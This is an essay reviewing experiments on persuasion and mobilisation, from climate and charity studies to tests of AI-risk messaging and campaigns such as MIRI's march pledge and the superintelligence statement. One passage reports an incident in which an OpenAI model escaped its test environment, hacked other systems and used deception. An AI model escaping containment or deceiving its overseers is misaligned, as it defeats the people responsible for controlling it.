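Hackenburg and colleagues also compared people who already supported the petition (above 5 on a seven-point scale) with everyone else. The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not yet support it, but raised signing mostly among those who did. The researchers checked whether this was because supporters' attitudes had no room to rise, and found that it didn't explain the pattern.

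This is encouraging for anyone trying to mobilise people who already agree in principle, since they can be the easiest to move to action. But many of the supporters in the experiment had probably never seen the petition before that day, whereas someone who had been reading the Singularity Institute's bulletins for years had already seen and ignored many requests. Supporters who needed only an easy opportunity may have donated long before, leaving a group that is harder to move.

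The researchers acknowledged two other limits. They paid participants about £12 an hour, and a campaign may struggle to get anyone to talk to its AI model for seven minutes. The actions also required little of participants, and nobody knows whether such a conversation would lead someone to change their diet, let alone their career.

### Ten messages that moved beliefs but not money

Climate campaigners also have an audience that largely agrees with them but does little, and researchers have tested their messages on a large scale. A megastudy tests many messages in one experiment with the same outcome measures, so readers can compare them directly.

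*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. The journal accepted the study's plan before the researchers collected their data, so publication didn't depend on the results. Six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten raised donations to an environmental cause.

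According to notes on *A registered report megastudy* on Fabio Giglietto's website, the message that most increased belief in climate change described the scientific consensus. It raised belief by about 3 points and lowered donations by about 4. Across the messages, effects on attitudes were either unrelated to effects on donations or went in the opposite direction. The drop in donations might be a fluke, since one of ten messages could easily look harmful by chance. But a campaign that chose its message by asking people what they believed would have chosen the consensus message.

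An earlier megastudy had a similar result. Researchers tested 11 approaches on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene's *the first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policy the most, and arousing negative emotions increased information sharing on social media the most. None of the approaches got people to put more effort into a task that planted trees.

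Stronger feelings don't seem to be enough either. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave American parents AI-generated letters written as if from the year 2050. Some letters came from a stranger and others from the parent's own child, with the child's name and an avatar the parent had chosen. A third group of parents read a dry report with the same content. The letters increased parents' empathy for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or on whether they donated a 50-cent bonus. The letter from the parent's own child did no better than the stranger's.

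That result is uncertain. The best estimate was that the child's letter raised the share who donated by 4 percentage points, but the data were compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a 10-point rise. The analysis also included only the 1,654 of 2,422 parents who had clicked through both of the futures on offer. Of these, 659 had read the report, while 515 and 480 had read the two letters, so the groups may no longer have been as similar as random assignment had made them.

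### Telling people that the action works

The most successful climate study tested exercises that often took more work than reading a message. In *A megastudy of behavioral interventions to catalyze public, political, and financial climate advocacy*, Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026) invited researchers and campaigners to submit ideas and tested 17 of them on 31,324 Americans. Participants could then sign up for a newsletter, write to their representative, donate, or commit to attending a march.

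The exercise with the most consistent effects dealt with the actions themselves. Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe it in the supplement to *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions to Catalyze Public, Political, and Financial Climate Advocacy*. Participants were asked whether sharing a video, donating to activists or joining a march could help fight climate change. Anyone who answered no to sharing or donating saw the word "Wrong!" and an explanation of why it does help. Participants also read about a campaign group that had helped advance climate policy. They then wrote about a friendship they had made through climate action, or imagined making one, and read that taking part would make them happier.

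Combining an argument about the effectiveness of climate action with a promise of good feelings raised public advocacy, such as sharing videos and agreeing to march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy by 6. Further analysis suggested that the combination worked mainly by strengthening the belief that action can be effective, though follow-up experiments found that neither part did as well alone. An exercise designed to make participants feel guilty about Americans' shared responsibility for past emissions had no significant effect on any kind of advocacy, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026).

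Much of this advocacy consisted of promises. In the control group, which did no exercise, 65% committed to attending a climate march, but only 19% reported signing a petition and 16% sharing a video. Very probably, far fewer than 65% ever marched. An exercise may raise such commitments partly by showing people which answer the researchers would like.

Two of the outcomes were real actions, because the researchers delivered the letters to representatives and passed on the donations. The best exercise for letters presented protecting the environment as patriotic. It raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would take the share from 41% in the control group to about 47%. The result was much the same when letters opposing climate action were excluded. The best exercise for donations described America's landscapes as pure and sacred, and asked people how disgusted they felt at the damage. It raised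 the average gift by 7% of the maximum. The exercise that did best at getting people to agree to march was not the best for either real action, though the leading exercises often had effects too similar to tell apart. Nobody knows how long any of the effects lasted, because only 25% of participants answered a follow-up two weeks later.

Campaigners can also go wrong by asking their audience what would motivate them. For *Tell don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on Facebook adverts for climate talks in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. People in focus groups had said they preferred a polite request to an urgent instruction. But LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media to increase public engagement* (2026) explains that when the adverts ran, reaching more than 350,000 users, the instruction got more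 clicks, especially alongside a picture of something like a flood. The advantage was largest in Birmingham and smallest in Cardiff.

Clicking on an advert is a very small action, and Glessmer (2026) points out that nobody knows whether the people who clicked went to the talks, and that some may have clicked out of curiosity or to confirm their prejudices. The adverts also went to the general public within 30 kilometres, and people who already cared about the subject might have preferred a different message. The trial shows that people are poor judges of which advert they will click on, but it provides little evidence about how to get people to attend a talk.

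Survey answers can predict behaviour better when the question is about one specific action. *Predicting the performance of Facebook advertisements about climate change using self-report data* compared survey answers about adverts with how the same adverts performed on Facebook. When people rated themselves 10 percentage points more likely to share one advert than another, the first got 55% more shares on average. A campaign that can't measure behaviour would do better to ask "Would you share this?" than "Do you find this convincing?"

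### A contest for the best argument

The early AI risk community relied on long arguments, and philosophers have tested whether arguments lead people to donate to charity. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, had tried several times with two colleagues to write one that did. Moving stories about children rescued by donations increased giving, but ordinary philosophical arguments never did. The three may have been bad at writing such arguments, so in 2019 Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman offered $1,000, half of it for charity, to whoever could write one that worked.

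They received about 100 entries and tested 20. Participants read one argument, learned that a tenth of them would win $10, and decided how much of it they would give to one of six charities if they won. In the final round, people who read a passage from a school physics textbook gave an average of $2.58, while the average for each of the five best arguments was between $3.32 and $3.98.

In the winning argument, which was very short, Peter Singer and Matthew Lindauer wrote that $25 can prevent someone from going blind from trachoma, an eye infection. They argued that most parents would pay $25,000 or more to save their own child's sight, and that a child in a poor country must matter more than a thousandth as much. This is close to the multiplication in Soares's *On caring*, but Singer and Lindauer applied it to one disease with a known price, and readers were asked to donate on the next page.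 However, readers had only a one in ten chance of winning the money they were promising to give, so a promise of $3.98 cost them 40 cents on average.

Readers also rated each text, including how persuasive it was and whether it had led them to give more. Only the winning argument scored detectably better than the physics passage, although the other four had each raised donations by at least 74 cents. However, *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, a later paper by Kirstan Brodie, Schwitzgebel and others, reports that people who read the five arguments became more positive about donating. People may notice that they approve of giving but not realise that a text caused this.

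The team then tested 90 of the entries on about 9,000 people to see what the best ones had in common (Schwitzgebel, The Splintered Mind, *what types of argument convince people*, 2024). Arguments that mentioned children brought in $3.76 on average, compared with $3.26 for the rest. Those that named a concrete benefit from a gift of about $10 brought in $3.75, compared with $3.44. Citing experts made no detectable difference. Appealing to the donor's self-interest seemed to reduce giving, and answering objections seemed to reduce it slightly.

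These features were not randomly assigned to the arguments, and many of them occurred together, so it is difficult to say which ones mattered. The team examined twenty features, so the result for answering objections could easily be due to chance. If it is real, it counts against the approach of the writers on LessWrong, who answered objections at great length. They also could not mention a child or give a reliable figure for what $10 would achieve.

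A philosophy teacher who commented on the results doubted that such a small gift mattered. Some of the teacher's students had started giving after reading Singer's best-known essay on famine, but those the teacher followed up with had stopped once the semester ended. Schwitzgebel agreed that lifetime giving would be a better measure, but said researchers have to use what they can realistically measure.

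### What students bought for lunch

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports a study of behaviour closer to ordinary life. The researchers divided 1,332 students in four philosophy classes into two groups. One group read an article arguing that it is wrong to eat meat from factory farms, and the other read an article by Singer on giving to charity. Each group then discussed its topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. Singer and Cokelet expected the students who read about meat to buy less of it. Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because philosophy professors are more likely than other professors to call eating meat wrong but report eating about as much.

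Schwitzgebel lost. About a week later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for the 495 students who had paid with their student cards. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The students didn't know that anyone was looking at their receipts, so they can't have been trying to please the researchers.

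A second measure showed no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for one campus restaurant, but only a third of them used it. Of those who did, 10% in each group bought something vegetarian or vegan. With so few purchases, the test could have missed an effect of almost 6 percentage points. The receipt analysis is also limited because the researchers had not preregistered it, the assignment of students was not fully random, and some of the "vegetarian" purchases were crisps or bottled water.

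A repeat of the study makes the main result more credible. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) report that meat fell from 51% to 42% of larger purchases among 113 students who took the class, and did not fall among 226 students who didn't take it. Half of the discussion groups first saw a film with factory-farm footage. The film made no detectable difference to students' opinions, or to how many pledged to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours.

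Overall, 39% took the pledge, but the rate ranged from 5% to 79% across discussion groups. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others, though the study did not test this effect. Yudkowsky admired a similar practice at his family's synagogue, where people called out their pledges.

Students' stated intentions only weakly predicted what they bought. In the first study, the correlation between planning to avoid factory-farmed meat and buying meat was −0.22. Other students read Singer's article on charity, which argued that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it away. Afterwards, they were less inclined to say they would avoid expensive luxuries than the students who had read about meat. The charity readers may have resented the argument, or it may have made them realise how much they would have to give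 up.

### Why some actions moved and others didn't

These results differ partly because some actions demand more money or effort than others. Signing a petition takes almost no effort, and a vegetarian sandwich costs about as much as a chicken one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, among the same people after the same conversation, the effect was smaller for actions that demanded more. But Voelkel and colleagues failed to increase donations even though people were giving from small sums, and the tree-planting task needed only some effort, so something else must matter as well.

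The content of the messages probably explains the difference between the two studies' results. Voelkel and colleagues tested short messages, mostly about climate change as a problem. In the study by Goldwert and colleagues, the exercise with the most consistent effects was about whether particular actions work, and participants could take those actions straight afterwards. This fits the idea that many supporters don't act because they doubt that acting would work. Two results fit less well. Information about impact was not among the best strategies for getting petition signatures. Both climate studies also included an appeal to purity, which raised donations in only one, perhaps because participants in that one also had to write about it.

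The audience matters too. A message for the general public has to persuade and mobilise people at the same time. In the petition studies, most of the people who signed because of the conversation needed no persuading. In the study by Goldwert and colleagues, most of the exercises had little effect on Republicans, who are on average less worried about the climate. The students also differed from most readers of an essay about AI, because their course required them to read the article and discuss it for most of an hour.

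In nearly all the successful experiments, people could act within minutes, on a page already open in front of them. The meat studies are the exception, where the effect lasted at least several weeks. But students faced the choice again every time they bought lunch, without needing a reminder. Even this effect may not be permanent. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar study by Andrew Jalil and others, in which students who had learned about meat's effects on the climate and on health cut their meat purchases from about 58% to 54%, but their purchases drifted back up over the academic year.

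In an ordinary week, nothing prompts people to consider giving to AI safety research. To give later, a supporter who has closed the page has to remember the cause, find the website again and decide a second time. This is a reason to ask people to set up a monthly donation while they are still reading, since the payments then continue until they cancel. None of these experiments tested that, and fewer people would agree to a monthly donation than to sign something, because a donation costs money.

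## Which messages about AI risk move the public, and to do what?

Most experiments on messages about AI risk measured only what people believed afterwards or said they would do. Advocates therefore have less evidence than climate campaigners, who can find out which messages raised donations.

### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, by then MIRI's president, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections Kestin had gathered from colleagues and others. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

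*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous surveys that attendees could fill in before and after the event. The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers were matched across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

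The change in the median overstates how persuasive the event was, because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. Answers changed most among those who knew least about the subject.

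| Previous exposure to the argument | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The fall among the self-described experts comes from two people. There was no comparison group, and people who had just heard an author argue that everyone will die may have given a higher number out of politeness. Forty people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the remaining 89 would look easier to persuade than the whole audience. The two people on stage also wrote the study, and one of them had co-written the book.

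Even without these problems, the survey would be little evidence of whether the talk moved people to act. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Afterwards 96% did, a difference of two or three people. Most already supported the goal in principle, and nobody asked what they planned to do about it. If someone puts the chance of extinction at 50% and does nothing, raising their estimate to 70% probably won't make them act.

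### Do extinction stories crowd out nearer harms?

Some critics think warnings about extinction do harm even when people believe them, by drawing attention away from what AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how public debate deals with risk, quotes a *Nature* editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction. Headlines about catastrophe made them worry more about catastrophe, but no less about the immediate harms.

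Emma Hoes doesn't seem to have been hoping for this result. She called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom" in a post reproduced in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the paper. The commentary argues that worries about AI generally add to each other, and Fabrizio Gilardi likewise told the University of Zurich that the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

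The experiments are good evidence against the idea that a person has a fixed amount of worry about AI. But newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time for debate, even if a participant can be very concerned about every risk on a list. Critics who fear that extinction will take up politicians' time could therefore still be right. For campaigners, the results weaken one reason to avoid the subject of extinction, which is that it might make people worry less about nearer harms. They also give campaigners a different reason to avoid it, since people already cared more about those harms.

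### Fear, hope and what people say they will do

Johanna Roniger also asked about intentions, in an experiment for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, either because someone misused it or because it got out of control. One dealt only with the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and moved to hope.

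The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of its readers who rated the risk as extremely low was a third of the control group's. Readers found this article less credible than the others, and the effect might have been larger if they hadn't.

All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. Those readers were also more inclined to think that regulation would work. When Roniger asked about a six-month pause in some AI development, support was highest among readers of the frightening article, and people who felt more hopeful tended to support the pause less. That makes sense, because people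 who have just read that experts are making progress have less reason to want a pause. Campaigns for a pause and for a regulator might therefore need different articles.

Both the frightening and the hopeful article made people slightly more likely to say that they would look for more information within six months, and that they would start a conversation about the risks in that time. If behaviour changed only about half as much as intentions, as in Webb and Sheeran's review, the articles would prompt very little extra conversation.

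Roniger acknowledged that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotional tone, so some other difference between the articles, such as a clearer explanation, could have produced the results. Lightspeed Grants, which funded work on existential risk, helped pay for the study.

### When fear gets people to act

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change people's behaviour by frightening them. According to *Appeal to fear in health care*, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach found in 1953 that such messages can fail when an anxious audience stops paying attention, turns against the speaker, or later avoids the subject by forgetting it or playing it down.

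Kim Witte later proposed a theory of when this happens, the extended parallel process model. According to *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat*, people first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems serious, they then judge the efficacy of the recommended action. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of interactive stories about heavy drinking, describes two possible responses. People who think they can do something about the threat try to control the danger by taking the recommended action, while others try to control their fear, for example by rejecting the message.

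An article about extinction can make the threat look as severe as possible, but it often ends by calling for an international treaty, which most readers can't negotiate. A leaflet about tetanus, by contrast, can give the address of a clinic. According to Witte's theory, making the article more frightening without adding something readers can do might only make them put it down sooner.

The evidence for fear appeals in general is fairly good. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people and found an average effect of d = 0.29 on a combination of attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This means the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The messages worked better when they said the recommended action was effective, and when people had to do it only once. The analysis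 found no circumstances in which the messages backfired. These results somewhat support Witte's advice to include an effective action, but not the prediction that fear without one will drive people away.

Combining results for attitudes and behaviour could hide a difference between them. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one article measured behaviour. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than those who saw one without the fear appeal. Researchers still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while some psychologists think they work only in very rare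 cases.

A message about climate change did backfire. In the 63-country study, gloomy messages increased sharing on social media the most, but they had no effect on climate beliefs or support for policy and made people put less effort into the task that planted trees, as members of the research team explained in Scientific American. Sharing bad news takes one click and may relieve some of the fear. Perhaps people who had just read how bad things were saw little point in planting a few more trees.

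### Two tests that ranked extinction last

Two organisations have compared extinction directly with other harms from AI. One is the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI. It ran its test in October 2025 with a communications agency and a think tank, and the results appear in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025). The test used 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, extinction, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

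Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall. They came last or second-last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that extinction was the worst theme "across all demographics".

A message can score low here and still be persuasive. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling", so if a message's score is the first count minus the second, the scores of all 18 must add up to zero. Some would have had negative scores even if each of them would have persuaded thousands of people to write to Congress. The method is good for choosing between messages once a campaign has decided to send one, but it can't show whether any of them is better than sending none.

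It also can't show what people would do. In the Extinction Rebellion trial by Shreedhar and colleagues, stated preferences poorly predicted clicks. Concern about jobs, the winning theme, may not lead to action either. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message can also change the ranking. One mental health message described an AI that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real. It scored so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. The three extinction messages may have been weak examples too.

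In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and compared how 11 arguments affected their willingness to act. Environmental damage ranked first and extinction last, according to the lab's account in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). Job losses, the harm people mentioned most often without prompting, ranked much lower than the environment. Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety.

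The lab combined its results in an index. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index measures each argument relative to the best one. If so, extinction's 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. If scores are proportional to each argument's effect, an environmental argument that raised willingness by 50 percentage points and an extinction argument that raised it by 7 would score 100 and 14, but so would arguments that raised it by 5 points and 0.7. Only the first result should change how a campaign spends its money.

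More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is the trial's most impressive figure, because it records behaviour and the petition's aim is close to what many AI safety campaigners want. But the total combines readers of all the arguments, so it doesn't show that those who read about extinction signed less often. If each person read one argument, each argument had about 315 readers. With about a quarter of them signing, a gap of less than about 7 percentage points between two arguments would be hard to distinguish from chance. The ranking is therefore much stronger evidence of what people said they were willing to do than of which argument produces signatures.

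The link with anger also calls for caution, because the researchers could control which argument people read but not how angry they became. People already inclined to protest may get angry more easily, in which case making others angry wouldn't lead them to protest.

Social Change Lab had sought $52,750 for research of this kind in a Manifund request, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, saying it wanted to help AI safety campaigners turn concern into participation. The request listed the Climate Emergency Fund among the lab's recent funders. By 2026, more than a third of that fund's grants were going to groups organising around data centres and AI, so a result favouring environmental messages suits it. This doesn't show that the fund paid for the trial or influenced it, and preregistration offers some protection against bias. These ties are still a reason to want someone outside both the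 AI safety and climate movements to repeat the trial.

Extinction ranked last in two tests that used different methods in different countries, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. The top-ranked theme differed between the tests. Jobs came first in Seismic's, but it had no environmental theme, and data centres might have ranked higher if respondents had been able to choose them.

### Why did extinction do badly?

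Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People avoid reminders of death, and when reminded, they hold on harder to what they already believe. People also underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. Finally, they engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

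The idea that people avoid thinking about death fits the evidence worst. If readers protected themselves by dismissing the danger, Roniger's frightening article should have increased the share who called the danger extremely low, but that share fell by two-thirds. In Seismic's own test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, though they also described deaths in enormous numbers. People might still believe a frightening message and then avoid acting on it, but Seismic's test didn't measure that.

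The nuclear war film *The Day After* is a possible counterexample to the idea that people can't relate to the end of the world. Around 100 million Americans watched it on television on 20 November 1983. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing a 1989 study by Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak, count it among films that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public. They argue that nuclear war wasn't abstract in 1983, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

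They may be right, but the viewers also had a movement to join. In June 1982 about a million people had marched in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race. In Witte's terms, the movement added efficacy to the film's threat. The size of the march also shows that many people were already worried, which makes it hard to credit the film with changing public opinion. Families chose whether to watch, so comparing viewers with everyone else would partly measure prior interest in nuclear war. If the film influenced policy, it may have done so through one viewer, President Reagan, who saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed".

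If extinction is too abstract, a concrete example should help. In July and August 2026 the research company Engagious played scripts about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In the first round, participants heard that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

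Then details emerged of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment, hacked others and used deception. The second script described this incident instead of the executives' warnings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

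Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed several other things between the rounds. In the new script, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropped an argument that AI makes people stupid, which AI users had not believed about themselves. The participants and the news had changed as well. Even so, the explanation is plausible. Many people don't trust executives enough to accept their warnings, but they can judge an incident for themselves. Describing an incident can also make catastrophe less abstract than the word "extinction" on a list of messages. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes another experiment, which suggests that vivid stories raise concern about AI, particularly when they put a human face to the risks.

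Making a risk feel closer doesn't always change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story about their own lives with help from an AI system that knew something about their circumstances. In one experiment the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding, and in the other it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Compared with reading an expert's story on the same issue, writing one made the dangers feel closer by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. It increased support for action against satellite attacks by 0.54 standard deviations, but support for science funding by only 0.16. Support for science funding also wasn't clearly higher than among people who had used the system to write about something unrelated.

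Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarising. People who knew little about the issue beforehand also tended to move more, like the newcomers at Harvard. AI extinction is still unfamiliar to much of the public, so it may resemble satellite security more than science funding, though it could lose this advantage if parties take sides on it.

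### Which harm to put first

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk to the public about jobs and children. They expect this to create demand for regulation that could also reduce the larger dangers. Social Change Lab's results similarly suggest focusing on data centres. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also advises advocates to use real examples of harm to communities, but it aims to get people to see AI as a social justice issue.

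An organiser from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, used to agree with this strategy but now opposes it. The organiser had expected people who joined for any reason to come to care about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to care about animals. When PauseAI tried the strategy, the administrators of a Facebook group of about 80,000 people opposed to AI-generated art shared its material, and nobody responded. A few media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. After thinking it over for about a year, the organiser decided that PauseAI should lead with extinction in everything it does.

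PauseAI had hardly any recruits who joined over other issues, so its experience can't show whether such recruits come to care about extinction, though people sometimes cite experiences like this as evidence that they never do. The organiser saw the effort fail at an earlier step, when artists who were angry about AI didn't join a group whose main concern was something else. They may have noticed that PauseAI's interest in copyright was secondary. An artists' union making the same appeal might have done better. Copyright was also not among the harms that did well in either test, and the experience isn't evidence about how parents worried about chatbots or farmers worried about water would respond.

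The organiser's second objection was that even a successful campaign on another issue would have pointed PauseAI in the wrong direction. In Uruguay, for example, campaigners objected that a planned Google data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. According to Waging Nonviolence, the project went ahead after Google agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water. This helped people who needed the water, but it would do little for someone worried about what the computers inside might eventually do. The value of an environmental campaign to people who fear extinction depends on what it demands, since a moratorium on all new data centres would probably slow AI development.

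Nearer harms attract more people, but those people may not go on to reduce extinction risk. Suppose that 1,000 people read about data centres and 100 of them act, while another 1,000 read about extinction and 20 act. A campaigner who cares only about extinction should prefer the first message if more than 20 of its 100 recruits go on to do something that reduces that risk, and if their actions are as useful as those of the other 20. None of the trials followed people long enough to show whether this happens. Social Change Lab's petition avoids part of the problem, because it asked for AI regulation whatever harm people had read about.

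In Engagious's first round of focus groups, participants supported all six policies described to them, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government tests of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives disliked regulation in general but were more open to these specific measures. If this holds outside a few focus groups, campaigners could get public support for safety rules from people who have never accepted the argument about extinction. They would find it harder to get support for a long worldwide halt, which is difficult to justify to someone worried only about jobs.

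As a compromise, Engagious recommends a script that begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, turns to the Hugging Face incident, and only then raises the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. But it didn't test the same material in the opposite order, so the incident may have produced most of the effect regardless of where it appeared.

The compromise won't satisfy people who think that hiding the main point for several minutes is part of the problem. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if you sound ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if you talk about it as obvious and serious. The Seismic test couldn't examine this, because its respondents read short messages on a screen. An experimenter could test it by having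 the same actor give the same speech about extinction to two randomly assigned groups, apologetically to one and plainly to the other, and then asking both groups to sign a petition.

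## What have public campaigns since 2023 got people to do?

Until recently, few people in AI safety tried to reach the general public. Advocates mostly took jobs at AI companies, in government or at think tanks and argued for caution from there, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Transformer credits this approach with results such as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later rescinded. Since 2023 some advocates have tried to build a mass movement instead.

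MIRI changed more than most. Until about 2022 it worked mainly on technical research, much of which it kept private for fear of hastening dangerous AI. An ambitious research project in 2020 and 2021 achieved almost nothing. MIRI now mainly tries to warn people about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and to work out how governments could stop companies from building it. MIRI called Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its "major attempt to warn the policy world and the general public about AI".

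The book became a New York Times bestseller, although MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting it than it earned. Millions of people have watched interviews with the two men. MIRI says its conversations with politicians have become more productive, but admits it doesn't yet know how much action will follow.

### A march that needs 100,000 people

MIRI asks its readers to contact their representatives and to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty. The pledge takes effect only if 100,000 people make it. *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, a post by the designer of the pledge page, explains that small protests may not achieve anything. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a small march can send the wrong message.

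The pledge is a clever answer to the problem Klandermans described, that people stay at home because they expect a low turnout. People who make the pledge don't have to guess how many others will come. But the counter on the page showed 1,056 pledges, about 1% of the target, and 1,896 people had signed up to be notified.

Only 1,056 people have pledged, which is a poor result when the pledge commits no one to marching unless 100,000 people make it. The counter may put people off pledging, because it shows that the march won't happen soon. A target of 2,000 would have looked within reach, but a march of 2,000 people wouldn't make much of an impression on Washington.

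### Putting a name to it

Far more people have signed statements. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, thought that many people already held this view but didn't feel free to say so. The institute's newsletter reported almost 65,000 signatures soon afterwards. ControlAI (2025), a British nonprofit that campaigns for the same ban, reported more than 100,000 by 12 November. *Cheat Sheet*, a 2026 handout for activists, lists more than 136,000.

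Roughly three-quarters of those people signed in the first three weeks, and only about 36,000 more signed over the next three months or longer. The statement may have quickly reached most of the people who were ready to sign it, or journalists may have stopped writing about it. The totals fit both explanations, but if signing slowed because journalists lost interest, another burst of publicity would bring in many more names.

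A newer campaign, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, may provide some evidence on this. It asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and is promoted by YouTubers and other creators with a combined total of more than 300 million subscribers. If one subscriber in 1,000 signed, the campaign would collect 300,000 names, over twice as many as the 2025 statement, though the subscriber total counts many people more than once. The organisers ask for a postcode so that they can send each signature to the signer's representative.

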